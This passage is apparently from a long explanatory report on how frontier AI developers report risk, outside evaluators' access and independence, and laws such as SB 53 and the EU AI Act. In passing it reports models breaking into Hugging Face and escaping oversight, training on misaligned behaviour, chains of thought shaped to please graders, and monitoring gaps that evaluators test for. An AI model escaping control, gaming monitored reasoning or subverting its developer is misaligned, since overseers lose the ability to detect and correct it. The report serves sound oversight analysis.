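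Outsiders had not always been more alarmed than the developer. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, METR had suspected Anthropic's staff of overestimating how much an earlier model helped them. Anthropic's public claim in August, though cautious, was closer to METR's later estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was.

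### What Anthropic removed

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text from the public version: the text could help people misuse AI, or it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would not benefit the public enough. METR saw everything Anthropic removed. The cuts were small and covered matters such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. METR thought the cuts were reasonable and accurately marked in the public version.

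Only two of Anthropic's cuts affected METR's assessment. One concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, after adjusting for better methods. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed, and the company added some details.

Those cuts were to Anthropic's own report, but Anthropic has also had power over what METR publishes. It could have blocked the October 20 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had agreed to their terms before the company announced a new approach to outside evaluators. The reviewers made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing Anthropic's comments.

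On October 15, Anthropic announced a new approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising METR access similar to an employee's and stating that METR would publish its results. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analyses under this arrangement, according to 春夏冬's report on a Japanese news site, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

Anthropic could not block METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, but it could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, forecasts for future models and details of what might slow progress down. According to the report, Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster.

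METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when they depended on something Anthropic had removed, but it warned that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". In 2025 METR had endorsed Anthropic's reasons for its cuts. This time, Brinsa notes, it reported the company's reason without endorsing it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the information was commercially sensitive.

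The commercial reason for the cuts is believable, since a rival would surely like to know which research methods are working at Anthropic. But the cuts also leave readers unable to tell how strong the evidence for a dangerous acceleration is. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

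Anthropic also influenced what METR looked at. Midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety work. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But the public did not get an outside check on a question where the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

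### Failures that developers found themselves

Some of the most damaging information about Anthropic came from its own August risk report, which disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over 11 months. Anthropic had not noticed this when it wrote its February report, so it retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.

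This is unusually clear evidence that a developer's report understated a risk, because the developer itself later reached that conclusion. It also suggests that the understatement was unintentional. Anthropic's authors could not have included a failure they did not know about, and the company published the details after discovering the failure.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic also admitted in the August report that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and that it had once failed to monitor unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

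Mowshowitz also lists a disclosure that Anthropic had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure during training, which is relevant to METR's 2025 objection. A model trained this way may learn to write chains of thought that score well, which would make them a less reliable guide to its intentions.

Anthropic also revealed an internal-use model, which it calls Model 2, that the public would not otherwise have known about. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

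Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports, but Anthropic's disclosures of its own mistakes changed his mind. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would reveal them all. His favourable view depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst mistakes, and readers cannot check whether it has.

OpenAI has acted on its own bad results too. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

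Even a candid developer cannot report failures it has not found. Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by its own. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US congressman Greg Casar objected that nothing in the company's response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them. Mowshowitz raises the same problem with the risk report, in which Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model.

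An outside author who received only Anthropic's summaries in February would also have missed the filter failure. To find it, they would have needed access to the underlying records and a reason to search them.

### Why the most open company attracts the most criticism

Anthropic appears so often here because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR examine them. Comparing companies by their number of known failures could therefore be misleading.

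Suppose two developers each make ten mistakes in their reports. The first gives outside reviewers enough access to find five of them, and the second gives reviewers no access. The public hears about five mistakes by the first developer and none by the second, so a customer who counts mistakes will prefer the second. But the second developer's reports may be worse, since no reviewer has helped to correct them.

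Anthropic's August report also gives critics a lot to dispute, because it is 186 pages long and sets out its argument claim by claim. Critics would find it harder to catch errors by a developer that published only a one-page verdict.

Outside reviews could also make the industry look better than it is, because a company that expects a bad review has more reason to refuse one. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the level of risk may therefore not extend to developers that haven't allowed a review. Even for Anthropic, the agreement is limited evidence that the ratings are correct. METR relied heavily on information from the company, and waiting a year to see whether a catastrophe happened wouldn't show whether the risk had been 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

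### What changed after the reviews

Anthropic fixed many of the problems that METR found in the pilot, and planned changes to the February report after METR criticised it. METR had also urged the company to report evidence that would give earlier warning than a staff survey. By August, Anthropic's private report contained at least one such indicator, which METR used to calculate the figure of 1.97. But Anthropic removed many of its measures of research speed from the public version, so ordinary readers benefited less from the improvement than METR did.

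Cases in which an outside review changed a decision are harder to find. METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in the pilot and in both reports on automated research, so those reviews gave the company little reason to withdraw a model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

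Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report itself, but it did not. Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time.

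## Rules that leave the developer as author

The mildest remedy is to let developers keep writing their own reports but tell them what to include or penalise them for misleading people. Researchers have drawn up several voluntary reporting standards. Governments have added legal duties, and older laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply.

### Three reporting standards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and chose 28 criteria. A developer has to explain which danger each test relates to, how it built and graded the test, how it tried to get the model's best performance, what the model scored, how people did on the same questions, and what it concludes. The developer gets full, half or no credit for each criterion.

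For full credit on one criterion, the developer must state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In a sample answer, a hypothetical developer commits in advance to treating a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that the model cannot solve laboratory problems like an expert, and to testing further if the score is higher. A developer that had published this rule could not easily decide afterwards that 65 percent was reassuring.

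STREAM also lets a developer leave out hazardous details without losing credit if the developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one developer. But OpenAI's account of one biology test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, its account of another met 8 of 22, and none of Google's accounts met more than 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another. None of them gave an example question, so readers could not tell whether Anthropic's private test of 33 questions about biological weapons required the model to plan something or just recall facts.

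Audit cards describe the circumstances of a test. Staufer and colleagues ask testers to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. They also ask testers to describe themselves, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Of the 20 reports they examined, only three included any information about how testers were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison, rather than the main testers.

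Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues launched in June 2026, need less work from developers because software collects results that are already public. For each score, the tool shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results, but it gives no grade. The typical benchmark had only 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled in. For tests of models acting as agents, none of the results included the test plan or the limits on the model, both of which are needed to repeat the test.

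### Applying STREAM to a current card

Some passages in Anthropic's September 2026 card do well on the STREAM checklist, and others do badly. Its first version covers only chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expected the checklist to be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

Anthropic's account of ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, would earn credit on several criteria. It states how many flaws the test covers, how a program scores the model's progress, and how the average score changed when an automatic message urged the model to continue.

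Anthropic's argument that the model cannot automate AI research is harder to check. Anthropic quotes none of the failures it relies on, so it would get no credit for examples under STREAM. STREAM would allow the redactions to Anthropic's measures of research speed if an independent body had seen the figures and vouched for them in the same document. METR's contribution to the September card would not meet that condition, because METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model was below any threshold.

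The checklist works best on tests with parts that readers can count. But the conclusion about automated research, which matters more than the ExploitBench score, depends mostly on judgment.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests are "highly flawed". A developer could give a model one attempt at 20 easy questions, with no tools, and report all of this precisely, with an example question and a margin of error. The report could score well on STREAM while providing almost no evidence about how dangerous the model is. Staufer and colleagues likewise scored only how thorough the reporting was. A tester who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would have received full marks for the item on review.

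Disclosing how a test worked is meant to help experts spot a weak one. Reed and colleagues could do this with OpenAI's virology result for o3 because OpenAI had stated which question format it used. But an official or customer without that expertise may mistake a completed checklist for a safety certificate. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

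### California's law

California was the first American state to require some of this reporting, through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A developer that learned to train powerful models with less computation could fall outside the law. State officials must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

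A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk and decides whether to release a model. It can still move a threshold, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change.

With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card. It must report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it can comply by reporting that none were. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

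Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

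SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their leading models, or about how they manage that risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An inflated coding score would not break this rule, because the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

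The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was worth about two million times that on its first day of trading, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the reduction among several late changes, along with the good-faith exception and a narrower definition of the incidents developers must report.

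Because of the narrower definition, SB 53 did not cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake.

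California sued OpenAI anyway. The attorney general served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed the case in mid-November. The first page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but for weeks ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

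CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in December the attorney general and a state senator proposed a stricter law that would impose "speed limits" on AI development.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish information about their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version would also have required yearly outside audits, as Bommasani and colleagues noted during the legislative debate. The final act is much closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

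The EU's AI Act has more demanding rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Most of the safety evidence goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

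A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that sign it must send the AI Office a detailed safety report on each model. They have to publish a summary only if it would help to assess or reduce the risk. They must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

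The Code requires that those evaluators get "appropriate" access but doesn't say exactly what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish three levels of access, ranging from only questioning the model and reading its answers to examining its internal workings, retraining it and seeing comprehensive information about how the developer made it. Evaluators' time has also varied widely. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other evaluators have had more than 20 business days.

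| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What developers publish** | Safety framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Information about their safety procedures | Summary of training data, and safety summaries where needed |
| **What they file** | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full safety reports under the Code; serious incidents |
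| **Outside evaluation** | Reported, not required | Not required | Normally required under the Code, with exceptions |
| **Misleading claims covered** | Those about catastrophic risk, unless honest and reasonable | False statements by large developers | Wrong, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission, even through negligence |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
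| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

The EU's fines could be far larger than the American ones. A company with yearly revenue of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. But its power to fine these developers is only four months old, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will apply the rules.

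### Customers and shareholders

Laws written long before modern AI may restrict developers' claims more broadly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

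The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. A developer that promised customers a secure model after barely testing it could therefore face FTC action even if it believed the promise. The inquiry has not yet established that either company broke the law.

Anthropic took on further duties by selling shares. Investors can sue if a prospectus misstates an important fact, or omits one that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to show that the company intended to deceive them. Now that the shares are trading, Anthropic must also publish regular reports, and Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements that affect investors' decisions, which could include statements in a system card. Under this rule, investors must show that the company misled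 them knowingly or recklessly.

The US Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue over silence alone, but can sue over half-truths. It compared a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing with one who eats it and tells his parents he had dessert. A developer that says nothing about a failed safety test is like the first child, but if it announces that its model "passed our safety tests" and leaves out the failure, it is more like the second.

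Many of the most important claims in a risk report are opinions, such as the verdict that risk is "very low". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's share offering, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it was formed and those facts would surprise a reasonable investor. Buyers might have a case if a company told them its model was safe without mentioning that it had skipped the obvious tests.

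These laws protect shareholders, however, and a risk to everyone else matters under them only if it would also matter to investors.

### Lies, selection and weak tests

A developer that invented a test result about a catastrophic danger would violate SB 53, and probably consumer and securities law too. Officials can prove such a lie by comparing the developer's public claims with its internal records. The laws make that easier by allowing subpoenas, requiring developers to keep unredacted documents, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing.

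Selective reporting is harder to punish than false reporting. Developers covered by SB 53 can't lawfully hide the result of a risk assessment that their own framework required. But they write the framework and decide what goes into the summary. If they run a test they never promised to run, they may have no duty to disclose it, even if the result was unfavorable. A developer that publishes the best score from many versions of a model has not said anything false if it labels the version accurately.

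Weak testing is harder still to address, because the developer may sincerely believe its conclusion. In the bargaining experiments, people with a stake in a dispute honestly misjudged the evidence. SB 53's good-faith exception could protect a developer that makes the same kind of mistake. The developer would still have to show that its statement was reasonable, but that may not be difficult when experts disagree about how to test for the danger.

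Rules that let developers write their own reports can leave them a lot of room to omit their doubts. In August, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The statement left out the company's doubts, but Anthropic would have a strong defence if anyone called it illegal, because it matched the company's best estimate.

The EU comes closest to regulating the quality of the tests, since it requires methods that reflect the state of the art. This should rule out a test that everyone in the field considers obsolete. It will help less with questions such as what score on a virology test indicates that a model is dangerous, because regulators have no accepted answer to enforce.

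### Whether liability makes companies say less

One objection to all these laws is that they discourage disclosure, because a company can't be sued for a statement it never made. A developer that publishes 200 pages about its model gives lawyers far more to examine than one that publishes ten. SB 53 also penalises developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to give the model ten attempts at every dangerous task.

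The good-faith exception only partly answers this serious objection. A company that expects to win in court may still want to avoid a lawsuit, so its lawyers may cut the frank passages that make the best risk reports useful, such as Anthropic's admission that its bioweapons filters had been off.

The main reply is that the law can also require disclosure. Suppose that, without any rules, an open developer publishes 20 useful facts about its model and a secretive one publishes two. A new law then requires both to publish ten particular facts, and fear of lawsuits stops them from volunteering any others. Readers now get 20 facts instead of 22. They lose ten from the open developer but gain eight from the secretive one, and they can compare the two companies on the same ten points.

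Whether that is a good trade depends on which facts the law requires. SB 53 requires summaries, which a developer can keep vague. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the amount of detail in developers' frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The report is sympathetic to the law's approach, and it discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

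Common rules could also make it easier for developers to be candid. If every large developer had to disclose the same kind of incident, reporting one would no longer single a company out for scrutiny, a problem Anthropic has complained about. Private filing can also help, because a developer may tell an official something it would never tell customers, but the public then has to trust the official to act on it.

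The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the type of liability matters too. Punishing omissions can make a company disclose more, but it also rewards listing every conceivable danger, which makes the important ones harder to find. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring a few specific facts, such as how many attempts a model had at each dangerous task and what score would have changed the developer's decision. A developer could report these facts in a few lines, and an official could check them against the developer's records.

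## When an outside evaluator is independent

Reporting rules are easier to enforce if someone other than the developer examines its records. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord that calls on AI developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence, say who is qualified to do the work or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by opening its records to a demanding critic, or by hiring the firm that designed its safeguards and asking it a few narrow questions. Desai's own company sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards, but customers and officials still need to tell these kinds of assessment apart.

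### The parts of independence

An evaluator can depend on a developer in several ways, and freedom from one does not bring freedom from the others. Seven questions cover most of them:

1. Who pays? An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy.
2. Who picks the evaluator? A developer with a choice may prefer a lenient one.
3. Who sets the questions? An evaluator hired to look at biology can truthfully report no problems and never examine cybersecurity.
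4. Who grants access? Evaluators can't find a fault in records they never see.
5. Who controls publication? A developer with a veto can keep the worst findings from readers.
6. Who may hire whom next? People may go easy on a company they hope to join.
7. Who holds shares? An evaluator may own part of the developer or of a rival, and so may the donors who fund it.

An evaluator's freedom to publish may matter more to its independence than pay, which gets the most attention. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the results. Some testers declined the payment. But the excerpts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and treated results from unreleased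 models as confidential. The contract terms were also confidential, so a tester needed permission to disclose them.

OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, published reports after such reviews. If OpenAI refused to approve any reports, readers could not see them.

Suppose one evaluator charges a developer $500,000 but can publish whatever it likes, while another works for free but needs the developer's approval to publish. If both find the same serious flaw, the public is more likely to hear about it from the paid evaluator.

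### AEF-1 and the reasonable outsider

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to write down what independence requires. Its standard, AEF-1, comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the computational social scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises the standard's main clauses on conflicts of interest.

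AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Beyond that, it relies mostly on disclosure. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor.

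An evaluator can use the AEF-1 standard to describe an arrangement that isn't fully independent, as Transluce plans to do in its report on OpenAI. An evaluation with a completed AEF-1 checklist may therefore still have serious limits, and readers need to read the answers.

METR's own policy has a broader test, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also quotes. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the work. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all of this.

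This test can catch conflicts that nobody thought to put on a checklist, such as a close friendship with the head of the team under review. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. The medical residents who thought drug promotions swayed their colleagues but not themselves would probably have passed this test easily. A checklist is less flexible, but outsiders can more easily confirm the answers.

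### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

An evaluator can lose trust even when no one has proved any of its results wrong, as happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI created and OpenAI secretly funded. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models.

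OpenAI paid for the problems and also had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding earlier, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying for them. Epoch later said it had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

Besides OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems, Epoch had one safeguard, a set of problems it kept from the company. A model trained on the other problems should do better on those than on the hidden ones. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of 250 problems its developer has seen, but only 10 percent of 50 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that something was wrong. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance, so a small hidden set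 can reveal blatant cheating but not a modest advantage.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which solved only about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different model in December, and the test settings and set of problems may also have differed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch published a figure less than half its funder's, which is good evidence that the funding did not stop it from reporting unwelcome results.

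Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by disclosing the funding and OpenAI's access when it launched the benchmark. Mathematicians could then have considered both facts when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have done the same when judging the first o3 score.

### The promise of employee-like access

An evaluator that fully controls its report may still have little information to put in it. Until recently, outsiders often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before customers get it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors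 cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, are meant to solve this. In September 2026, after details of the break-in alarmed people in the field, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

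*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a safety report was misleading, since customers may be relying on that report in the meantime.

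At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' pledges but warned that the result might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims, which would make it harder for the developer to steer them towards something less important.

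Anthropic's embedded arrangement with METR led to the November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. It also led to a dispute over what Anthropic had cut from the assessment.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. The first three evaluate AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

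| Evaluator | Task | Length and access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports. OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
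| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internal workings | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own monitors missed | Copies of the model from different stages of the run, plus training, test and monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
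| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and their raw chains of thought | No pay. OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information. Disputes can go to executives and a board committee |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and workspace, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

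If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee may be more willing than a product manager to accept bad news, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The committee will receive the full report, so if the most worrying behaviour turned up in an internal model, the committee would learn about it but the public would not.

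These terms are clearly better than those in OpenAI's contract excerpts from 2025, because they let readers find out that evidence is missing even if they may not see it. Transluce can publish its working conditions, list the access it requested but did not get, and tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the agreement.

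Apollo Research and Transluce take opposite views on pay. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because evaluators deserve proper compensation. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Transluce avoids depending on OpenAI's money for this pilot, but an evaluator that turns down fees has to raise its budget elsewhere, often from donors who may have conflicts of their own.

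### What the critics wanted

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices and is glad that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, but he argues that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise from September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. This seems right, since Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and it makes Goodfire closer to a second-party evaluator than a third-party one.

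According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

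Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something about a manager may therefore hesitate to approach Apollo.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo can still use a tip to decide which records to ask for, but it needs OpenAI to provide them.

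OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to particular safety claims.

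This is a reasonable defence of the pilot as a first step, since a company might well want to test its security arrangements before letting outsiders see everything. But it does not address the complaint about the promise, because Altman had offered employee-like access and OpenAI knew in September that there were no standards.

Nightingale's researchers think the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026).

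The way someone selects records for an outside evaluator can matter more than how many the evaluator gets. For example, one of Apollo's four tasks is to assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developer during internal use. Suppose a model does try in one session out of every 10,000. If Apollo checked 30,000 sessions chosen at random, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing every attempt (0.9999 multiplied by itself 30,000 times). If OpenAI chose the sessions, this calculation would no longer work, because the company could have left out the ones with attempts without realising it.

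### The dismissed researchers

Employees also need to know that they can safely talk to an evaluator. Between Altman's pledge and the agreements, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the researchers had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

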